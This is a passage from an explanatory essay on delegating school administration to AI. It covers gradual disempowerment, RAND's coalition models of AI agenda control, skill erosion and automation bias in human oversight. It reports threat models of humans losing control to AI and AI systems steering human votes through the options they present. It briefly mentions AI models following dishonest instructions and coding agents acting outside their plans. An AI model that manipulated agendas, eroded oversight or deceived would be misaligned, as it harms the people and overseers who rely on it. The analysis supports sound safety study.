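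Another reason for suspicion is that the school itself predicts whether teachers would agree, and it benefits when the answer is yes. If it never asks anyone, it can't find out that it was wrong. It could test its predictions by asking a random sample of teachers first, or by asking everyone afterwards whether they would have agreed.

The redundancy ranking needs a different version of the argument, because losing her job is not for the teacher's own good. A supporter would have to say that she would have agreed to the method before she knew who would lose their job. The Conversable Economist argues this way about bail. He would prefer an algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail decision and he did not know who the judge would be. Many people might share that preference, but it depends on not knowing. Somebody who learned that a lenient judge had the case might change his mind, and a teacher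 who has been ill a lot can already guess how she would fare in a ranking that counts absences. This version therefore gives the school a good reason to agree the method with its staff in a year when it is not cutting posts, but not a reason to adopt it without asking them.

Hypothetical consent justifies an action best when the school cannot ask in time, or when asking would burden people more than the action would. If there is a gas leak, a system may send classes outside and text parents without anybody's agreement. It may also move a lesson from room 12 to room 14 because a radiator has broken, provided the office tells the teacher and can move it back. The November cover notices are harder to justify because nobody can give back a lost free period, although most teachers would probably accept a fair share of cover. Hypothetical consent does not justify the January letters. Parents might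 well accept an attendance letter drafted by software, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing to be misled about who wrote it.

### Who gains and who bears the errors

A school can be better off on average while some people in it are worse off. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave randomly chosen teachers in a Turkish school chain an AI assistant for preparing materials. These teachers' pupils became slightly less motivated, by 0.11 standard deviations. Average results did not change, but the pupils of weaker teachers did worse. According to The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, the trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks, and the comparison group could use other AI tools.

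The draft has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers did not watch any lessons, so they can only guess at the cause of what they found. The finding is still a warning, because the teachers chose whether to use the tool but the pupils had to sit through the resulting lessons. Kirschner concludes from the study in *Efficient ≠ Good* that saving teachers' time is not the same as improving learning.

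At Alder Road, the deputy saves an afternoon and the vendor earns its fee, but the teacher who has to rearrange a hospital call gains nothing. Staff may also lose the time that AI saves them. If each of the sixty teachers saved 49 minutes a week, the total would be 49 hours, and a governor looking for cuts could decide that the school needs one fewer post. This worry is plausible, since City AM's *UK eyes AI in classrooms as schools face staffing strain* reports that ministers want ways to manage teacher shortages without major increases in spending.

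Supporters can reply that human decisions also harm people who gain nothing from them. Boston's old school hours were set without an algorithm, and the disadvantage to the children with the earliest starts attracted less attention than the plan to remove it. A school can also share the software's benefits while continuing to use it. Alder Road could promise that saved time will stay as planning time, check whether the same few teachers keep getting the awkward cover lessons, and give anyone the system treats wrongly a quick way to have it put right.

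That is a good answer to the complaint about distribution, but only for schools that do these things. If better results justify acting without people's agreement, the school has to measure them by recording gaps, split lessons, cover and complaints before it brings in the AI and again afterwards. Few schools have the spare time to do this well. Even AIEOU's *AI in School Management*, an enthusiastic account of what AI can do for head teachers, concludes that AI should not be solely responsible for major decisions. A ten-week trial would also miss harms that take years to appear, such as a deputy losing the ability to build a timetable by hand.

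## The view that separate permissions can add up to a loss of human control

In a hypothetical example, Alder Road school hands one more job to an AI system each year for the next five years. Each time, the governors approve a clear mandate, the staff agree to it, the system works well and a person signs anything serious.

| Year | Job handed over | Reason at the time | What people stop doing |
|---|---|---|---|
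| 1 | Arranging cover | Saves the office an hour each morning | Hearing from a sick teacher why she is off again |
| 2 | Attendance letters | Parents hear sooner | Phoning home |
| 3 | The timetable | The deputy who built it has left | Learning to build one |
| 4 | Replies to complaints | Parents get an answer within a day | Reading complaints |
| 5 | Draft staffing plans | Governors get two costed options | Seeing the options that the system rejected |

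Nobody could say in which year Alder Road made its mistake. A governor considering the fourth handover compares it with the school after the third, so every step looks small. By the fifth year, though, few people at the school could run it without the system or would notice if the system ran it badly. On this view, the governors should have judged the permissions together, because consent and a valid mandate for each one do not protect the school against their combined effect.

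### Influence without a vote

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They write about economies, cultures and states rather than schools, and fear that people could permanently lose influence over all three without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they think people keep it aligned in two ways. People influence it explicitly when they vote, strike or take their money elsewhere. They also influence it implicitly, because it cannot function without their work and judgement and so has a reason to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an institution do without it.

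The clearest example given for this view is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Other governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and have educated them and extended their rights partly for that reason. A rentier state needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might end up in the same position.

Schools depend on people in a similar way. A head who relies on teachers' goodwill for cover has to listen to their complaints about it. A clerk who thinks a letter is cruel can say so before she posts it, although no policy gives her a veto. When people and AI models received the same dishonest instructions in the die-roll experiments, the people refused far more often. A school that replaces the clerk with an AI system may therefore lose an unwritten check.

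### How one handover leads to the next

The process starts with competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that let AI systems make faster and cheaper decisions to outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight. Managers who dislike the change may still have to adopt it. State schools compete less, but if neighbouring schools answer parents within an hour and spend less on administration, Alder Road's governors will ask why their school does not.

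The need for human judgement then falls, sometimes before the AI is ready to replace it. Once people expect a machine to take over a skill, they have less reason to pay for training in it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". When the deputy leaves in year 3, sending her successor on a timetabling course looks like a waste of money. Nobody at the school can then build a timetable, which gives the school another reason to rely on the software.

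Feedback also weakens, because fewer people see what goes wrong and the school has less need of those who do. This can happen even if the system follows its instructions perfectly. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), a draft law article, goes further. It argues that AI short-circuits decision-making and isolates people, so that an institution has "a half-life" as soon as it deploys AI. That claim is too sweeping for a school that uses AI to book rooms. It fits year 4 better, when a head who no longer reads complaints can miss that six of them concern the same corridor.

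By then, it is hard for the school to go back. It has spent the money it saved, the staff who knew the old method have left, and the records may be in the vendor's format. Because going back is hard, the next handover looks better than it otherwise would.

People may not feel that they are losing anything. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer and better served than before but have less say. Alder Road's parents would be relatively disempowered. Their letters come sooner and their complaints get quick answers, so a satisfaction survey might show improvement every year.

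The remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages to AI and the state supports them instead, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a later essay by one of the paper's authors, describes how people tend to answer each worry by pointing to another institution. They say the state will redistribute the money and democratic culture will control the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but these institutions may all come to need people less at the same time. A teaching union has the same difficulty, since its bargaining power comes largely from the school's need for its members' work.

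Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Their conclusion about humanity depends on several further assumptions, above all that AI becomes better than people at almost everything. People could lose control of a single organisation in the same way under much weaker assumptions.

### The RAND model

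In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, try to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive once any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

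- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle which choices;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- their composition, including how many members are human.

On this view, people can lose influence over decisions in three ways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in a decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In AI agenda control, people still decide, but an AI determines which options reach them. The formal end state is a single minimal coalition that can decide every choice.

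An invented example, not one of Moon and Boudreaux's, shows how the metrics work. Alder Road's staffing committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so the committee has 10 minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. The governors then give two of the seats to AI systems.

| Minimal coalition | Number before | Number after |
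|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 10 | 1 |
| Two humans and one AI | 0 | 6 |
| One human and two AIs | 0 | 3 |

The minimal coalition is still the same size, but its composition has changed a great deal, which measuring size alone would not show. Before, any three people could carry a decision against the other two members. Now the humans can outvote the AIs only if all three humans agree.

The two AIs have more power if they always vote together, because they then need only one human vote to win. If each human is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the AIs lose only when all three humans oppose them, so they win 7 times out of 8. Each human is then on the winning side 62.5 per cent of the time, down from 68.75 per cent when all five members were people voting in this way.

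Two systems may not always agree, but if they are built on the same model and read the same files, they could easily agree more often than two governors would. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate, at least at first, so a few systems may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

If a third seat went to an AI that also voted with the other two, the three AIs could decide everything, however the two humans voted. This committee would then have reached the end state, with a single minimal coalition. But a school whose head decides everything also has a single minimal coalition, with one human member. The end state is therefore a concentration of power, and an observer has to look at who is in the coalition to know whether people or machines hold it.

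### Two options out of six

Now suppose people hold all five seats again, so all 10 minimal coalitions are human, as they were at the start. An AI system considers six plans for saving money and picks one of the 15 possible pairs for the committee to vote on. The members cannot adopt any of the other four plans, even if they would all prefer one of them.

Suppose all five members would rank the plans in the same order, from A, the best, to F, the worst. If the AI offers them only E and F, they all vote for E, and the minutes record a unanimous human decision in favour of the second-worst plan. The AI can get any plan except F chosen by pairing it with a worse one. The members can end up with a poor plan even if the AI has no aim of its own. For example, it might have dropped plan A because of a wrong figure in the staff records.

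Disagreement among the members gives whoever sets the agenda even more power. Suppose five members must choose between three plans, which would cut a post in physics, art or German. Two members prefer the physics cut, then art, then German. Two others prefer art, then German, then physics, and the fifth prefers German, then physics, then art. In straight votes, the physics cut beats art by 3 to 2, art beats German by 4 to 1, and German beats physics by 3 to 2. If the members first vote between art and German, and then between the winner and physics, the physics post is cut. If they first vote between physics and art, and then between the winner and German, the German post is cut. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's mind, provided that members vote for the plan they prefer at each stage.

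This is an old finding in political science. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, recalls that with the right agenda virtually any alternative can beat any other. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who has no vote but makes proposals as the process unfolds. The setter gains dictatorial power if the voters' preferences are exploitable. The model assumes that everyone's preferences are common knowledge. Timetabling software rarely has that much information, though a system with access to years of committee minutes could estimate people's preferences well.

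Moe also explains that real votes are usually stable because rules limit what anyone can do with the agenda. Alder Road could easily adopt such a rule by letting any member see the rejected plans and add one to the list. This would help only if somebody has time to read the plans and somebody on the staff can still write one without the system.

### Power that a count of votes misses

In the RAND paper *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the sociologist James Coleman (1968) studied a similar problem, the power that a group's rules give to its members. He warned that this kind of analysis is useful for making predictions but does not itself predict how people will behave. The five members could adopt whatever the AI recommends at every meeting. The AI would then have the real authority over the result, even though the members would hold all the formal authority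 and every minimal coalition would be human.

Counting coalitions also reveals little about people who were never on the committee. Most of Alder Road's teachers, and all its pupils, belong to no decisive coalition either before or after the AI arrives. They may still lose the implicit influence that comes from being needed, because a head teacher can stop needing them without any change in the votes.

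In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. These signs come closer to measuring real authority but are harder to interpret. A head who overrides one recommendation in fifty may have excellent software or may have stopped reading the recommendations. Boudreaux says his team is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new model could affect human decision-making where people use it.

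### Bad institutions before AI

Critics can object that institutions run by people have often treated people badly, as Boston did with its old school hours. A school's need for pupils has never given them much leverage over it, and some head teachers ignored their staff long before they could replace them with software. There is less to lose by automating an institution that was never responsive.

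Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They say only that institutions have been "fairly aligned", not that they are just. States have seized property and organised genocide with many people taking part. The researchers reply that even such regimes needed people to run them, which left those people with some influence and helped bring down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove this dependence on people.

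The reply works well for clerks, teachers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate, but less well for an eleven-year-old, whose refusal changes little. AI might even give weaker parties more influence, since a parent who struggles with formal English could use an assistant to write a strong appeal. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest, as one remedy, AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Whether handing a task to AI does damage therefore depends on who was guarding against abuses in the institution before, and whether the AI replaces them. Automating the cover rota does a school little harm if the old rota rewarded the head's friends, but automating complaints may do more if a conscientious deputy used to read them.

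### Resistance and reversal

A second objection is that people can take back what they have delegated. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), an earlier discussion of "collective disempowerment", stresses that giving up power to such systems is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. Boston, for example, withdrew its new school hours about two weeks after publishing them, and Houston stopped using its secret scores.

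*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most developed criticism of this kind. It argues that scenarios in which humans gradually lose control include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows or reverses the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries with different laws and labour traditions to follow different paths rather than all reach the same outcome.

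This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts a smooth decline, but less so for the claim that a decline could happen, which some of Jedlička's own points support. He notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He describes how sunk costs and routine make early choices hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on one railway gauge by law in 1846. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Resistance can succeed only if people notice what is happening, and each of Alder Road's handovers is too small and too convenient to provoke a strike.

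*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful way to separate a loss of influence from a permanent one. It uses two quantities. H, between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability, in given circumstances, that they keep meaningful influence or get it back. The probability of permanent loss is then

1 − Q

A low H does not imply a low Q. If software arranges all the cover at Alder Road, people have little influence over cover on an ordinary morning, but the office could arrange it by phone tomorrow. By year 5, however, the school may have little influence over its staffing plans and a poor chance of recovering it, because the people who could write a plan have left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not count dependence or temporary delegation as permanent disempowerment.

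In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human control might be irreversible. AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might lack the skills to take it back, and removing systems embedded in many decisions would be costly and complex. The first reason hardly applies to a school, whose governors can stop paying for the software. The other two do apply, and how serious they become depends on what the school does in the years before it needs to reverse anything.

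*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues against another hope, that better AI will solve the problem later. Companies and governments will build that AI, it argues, after weaker systems have changed what they want and which people they need. The better AI would not start out faithfully representing any particular citizen or teacher.

### The firm that switched off its software

The best direct evidence on lost skill in an organisation comes from accounting. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm whose managers discontinued software that handled the accounts for fixed assets (long-lasting property that a business owns). The software had seemed to work well, but its removal exposed how much skill the staff had lost, and the firm had to find ways to recover that skill.

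In a later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues examined how such a loss builds up, apparently in the same case. They report that growing reliance on automation made the workers and the organisation complacent. People became less aware of what the software was doing, less attentive to its output and less careful to maintain their own competence. Neither workers nor managers necessarily noticed. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that the accountants could not complete the task once the software was gone, which caused major problems for clients.

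This case fits the mechanism closely. The loss affected the whole firm, not just one employee, and stayed hidden for as long as the software ran. But according to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency that had caught his team off guard. The case also shows that an organisation can switch a system off and work on recovering what it lost, although its clients may suffer in the meantime.

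Some loss of skill is harmless, such as a clerk forgetting how to use a fax machine. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, says organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. He sees a problem where workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in when the automation fails. A head teacher who signs a staffing plan that nobody at the school could have written is in that position.

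Beyond this case, much of the support comes from models. In an economic model summarised by MIT, people learn less when AI gives them good answers, and so add less to what everyone knows. Moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit, and knowledge can pass a tipping point. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates governments that rely on AI more capable than any in use today. Human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can contest decisions and there are rules that direct attention to important problems. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not government records, and should carry little weight as forecasts.

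A Dutch welfare scandal is closer to evidence about a whole institution. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how automated systems tracked welfare benefits with minimal human intervention, and how the state falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The affair helped to bring down the government in 2021. It shows that an automated bureaucracy can harm many people before anyone stops it. It also counts against the idea that humans lose control permanently, since the Dutch political system could still hold ministers accountable.

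So it remains a prediction that many sensible permissions will add up to an irreversible loss of control. Defenders of this view can reply that waiting for proof is risky if the process destroys the means of reversing it. That argument could justify refusing almost any new technology, so it is more persuasive as a case for precautions that are easy to take. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. Sahoo would deliberately keep some decisions slow, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they don't practise it.

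For Alder Road, this could mean keeping one list of everything the system does and reviewing the whole list each summer, instead of renewing each permission separately. The office could arrange cover by phone for one week every term, and two members of staff could build the timetable for a single year group by hand. If they can't, the governors will find out while the former deputy is still around to teach the staff. The exercise would take up some of the time the school bought the software to save, and a head with three posts to cut will be tempted to cancel it.

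## Whether people check what an AI proposes or defer to it

The head's signature on Alder Road's redundancy ranking means little if she did not check the list first. Many rules for sensitive uses of AI rely on human oversight, in which a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops a system. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do this job, and most of the results are discouraging.

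### Early research on automation

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Linda Skitka and her colleagues examined in a 1999 study. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. A commission error is following the system's advice despite contrary evidence. The office at Alder Road would make an omission error if it failed to look for a missing pupil because the attendance software had not flagged him. It would make a commission error if, on the software's advice, it sent a warning letter to the parents of a girl whose hospital stay was in its own records. Green (2021) cites the 1999 study in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* for the point that automation may change which errors people make without reducing the total.

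In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when the system fails. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the remaining parts harder. If software arranges cover for absent staff on ordinary mornings, office staff handle only the mornings when nobody is free, and they no longer know who swapped with whom last week. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

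### Why people defer

Checking a redundancy ranking takes far more effort than checking a cover rota. The head would have to read sixty staff files, which is most of the work of making the ranking herself. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people overseeing older systems usually judged a single prediction or score, whereas a language model's output often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Aghion and Tirole's busy boss also leaves proposals unchecked for good reasons, so failing to check is not always a sign of bias.

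Confident wording makes an answer look as if somebody has already checked it, and people take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green cites studies that found this, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. If the ranking came with a neat paragraph about each teacher, the head might well assume that the system had assessed each case carefully.

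People are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring. In simulated court cases, seeing risk scores also led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. A ranking that shows days of absence in its first column could likewise make the head give attendance more weight, even when she moves teachers up or down the list.

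*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) cites studies suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Repeated requests for approval have a similar effect, as when people click through permission prompts without reading them.

Checking seems pointless when a system is usually right. Suppose a system gets 49 in every 50 attendance letters right. A head teacher who reads them all will find nothing wrong on most days and will reasonably start to skim. She will then be less alert than if the system made more mistakes, and she is likely to miss the letter that is wrong.

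Finally, deferring can feel safe. A head who follows the system and is wrong can say that she relied on approved software, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she takes the blame alone. Research that Green cites found that automation can weaken operators' sense of control and responsibility. Other studies found less automation bias among people who had to answer to others for their decisions. These findings fit the explanation, but they do not show that people defer to avoid blame.

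### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when an AI is wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

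Participants with access to AI had a chatbot, GPT-4o, built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants typed their own answers and could ignore the chatbot.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent. Their confidence averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without AI, and did not significantly fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

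Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They infer it from what participants answered, though, and a person who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and still found it convincing would count as having surrendered. The figure of 80 per cent also overstates the AI's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure:

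| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as participants without a time limit (72.3 against 74.6 per cent), so haste did not clearly make them more deferential. However, it made them worse at correcting the AI. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than participants without a time limit.

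In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which helped. Even these participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it.

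The table also gives a rough idea of how good an AI has to be before access to it helps. Let p be the share of its answers that are right. In the first experiment, people with AI would score

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

per cent on average, which is more than 45.8 whenever p is above about 0.36. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it did slightly better overall than people without it, despite all the errors they copied. For participants with pay and feedback the threshold rises to about 0.53, because they did better on their own. By the same reasoning, a conscientious head who knows her staff needs better software than a careless head does before it improves her decisions.

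This supports part of the case for delegation, because deferring to a decent system can improve the average result. But a better average does not help a teacher whom the system ranks wrongly.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response to a question is to decline to answer it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do so when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they did not know.

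Marcoccia and colleagues used the AI model Step 3.5 Flash because it was easy to build into the survey and got these questions wrong almost every time. Relying on it therefore could not count as sensible trust in a good adviser. Newer models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question.

| How people got the AI's advice | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
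| On request, from the live model | 36% | 6% |
| On request, from prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| On request, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. People with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone.

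When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They consulted the AI less often when they had the choice and got more questions right, but were still far less willing to decline than people without AI. Contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction, access to AI did not weaken the effect of the money on people's willingness to decline.

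For the head, the equivalent of "I don't know" is telling the governors that she can't yet say which posts to cut, which would be easier without a complete ranking in front of her. However, a school would not knowingly buy a system that is nearly always wrong, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### Evidence that people resist

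People sometimes rely on algorithms too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as the opposite of automation bias, and say that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which will dominate.

In several places, American judges have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so kept more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Across this research, Green finds that people both reject good advice and accept bad advice, so they are poor at telling when to defer.

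*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports the experiments most relevant to a school. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. None of the three studies showed any sign of automation bias. This is reassuring about algorithms in particular, but people can also defer too much to human experts.

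The second study, with 904 participants, found "selective adherence": people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. One example was a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If the head did the same, she might question the ranking when it surprised her and accept it when it confirmed a prejudice. She would overrule it often enough to look independent, but the result would still be unfair.

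The pattern did not appear in the third study, of 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials warier of discrimination. This makes it hard to know whether officials are generally less prone to selective adherence or were only more careful at the time.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. More encouragingly, an evaluation found that the staff overruled many of the algorithm's errors. So people can check what an AI proposes, at least when they have other information about the case and the authority to act on it.

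### From puzzles to a staffing list

The head teacher has several advantages over study participants who solved puzzles for small payments. She knows her teachers, has days rather than minutes to decide, and must defend her choice to the governors, the union and the person who loses the job. Her software, unlike the participants', was presumably not set up to be wrong half the time.

The head's task is harder in other ways. She would need days to redo a staffing plan, whereas participants could solve a puzzle again in a minute. Participants who became better at rejecting wrong answers learned straight away when they had made a mistake, but the head may never find out that the school would have managed better if it had cut a different post. They could also choose not to open the chatbot, while she starts with a finished list. If she corrects the two entries she knows to be wrong, she may feel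 that she has checked all sixty.

So the 80 per cent figure does not estimate how often head teachers sign bad lists. The experiments better support the more modest claim that access to an AI can make people more confident without making them better at spotting its errors.

Professionals can also trust an AI too much. London police officers using live facial recognition were supposed to oversee the system and could reject its matches, but they judged the matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. However, matching faces is a quicker and narrower task than planning a school's staffing, and the police did not know the people they were identifying well.

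Even experienced people can defer too much to an AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced software developers who oversee coding agents. The developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they don't cover actions the agent takes that were never in the plan.

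Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether they are still thinking for themselves. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found what they call disempowerment patterns, in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. The users rated these conversations favourably. A head teacher who is pleased with her software may therefore not notice that she has stopped questioning it.

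### Oversight as false assurance

If people are poor at catching an AI's errors, a rule that requires them to do so could make matters worse. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches:

- Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.
- Some give a person discretion to overrule the algorithm, although people often overrule it when it is right.
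- Some require "meaningful" oversight but do not define it. The usual ingredients are the power to overrule, an understanding of the system and attention to all the relevant information, and the evidence for each of them is weak.

Green argues that such policies give the public a false sense of security and let governments use algorithms that they would otherwise have to improve or drop. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway. The head would face the same difficulty if she told her staff that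 the ranking had made no difference to her decision.

Oversight can also move the blame to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system she had little control over. At Alder Road, the blame could fall on the office assistant who pressed "send" on forty letters in ten minutes, although the head approved the system and the vendor designed it. Someone who defers to the software because she expects to be able to blame it may be blamed herself.

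Institutions can benefit from this arrangement. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps determine what support job seekers receive. When people criticised it, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Mitchell and colleagues fear that the problem could also reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may produce more output of that kind, making careful review even less likely. This mechanism is plausible, but they have not measured it. One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway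 through a long plan. The reply is convincing for complicated tasks but less so for a weekly batch of attendance letters, which an office could learn to check quite well.

One weakness in the case against oversight is that much of the evidence measures whether people make predictions more accurate, while judges and head teachers have other aims. A head who overrules a ranking to keep the only teacher who speaks a pupil's home language may lower the plan's score and still be right. People may also want someone involved who can answer their questions, and that person need not predict better than the software. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not justify telling staff that the person will catch the system's mistakes.

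### Remedies

Two popular remedies do badly in tests. Green reports that explanations have not improved people's use of algorithmic predictions, and that showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. Automation bias also persists after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. Alder Road would therefore gain little from a line at the top of the ranking telling the head to check it carefully.

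There is better evidence that incentives, quick feedback and accountability get people to check proposals, though they only partly help. A school cannot tell the head whether each redundancy was correct, but it can give her feedback on smaller decisions, such as a weekly list of the attendance letters that brought a justified complaint. The school could also require her to defend a sample of her approvals to a governor, including ones where she agreed with the system.

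Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures but do not test them. One is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the AI's proposal. The head could then investigate every difference between her list and the system's. This addresses anchoring and leaves a record of what she thought before the software influenced her. But it is slow, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

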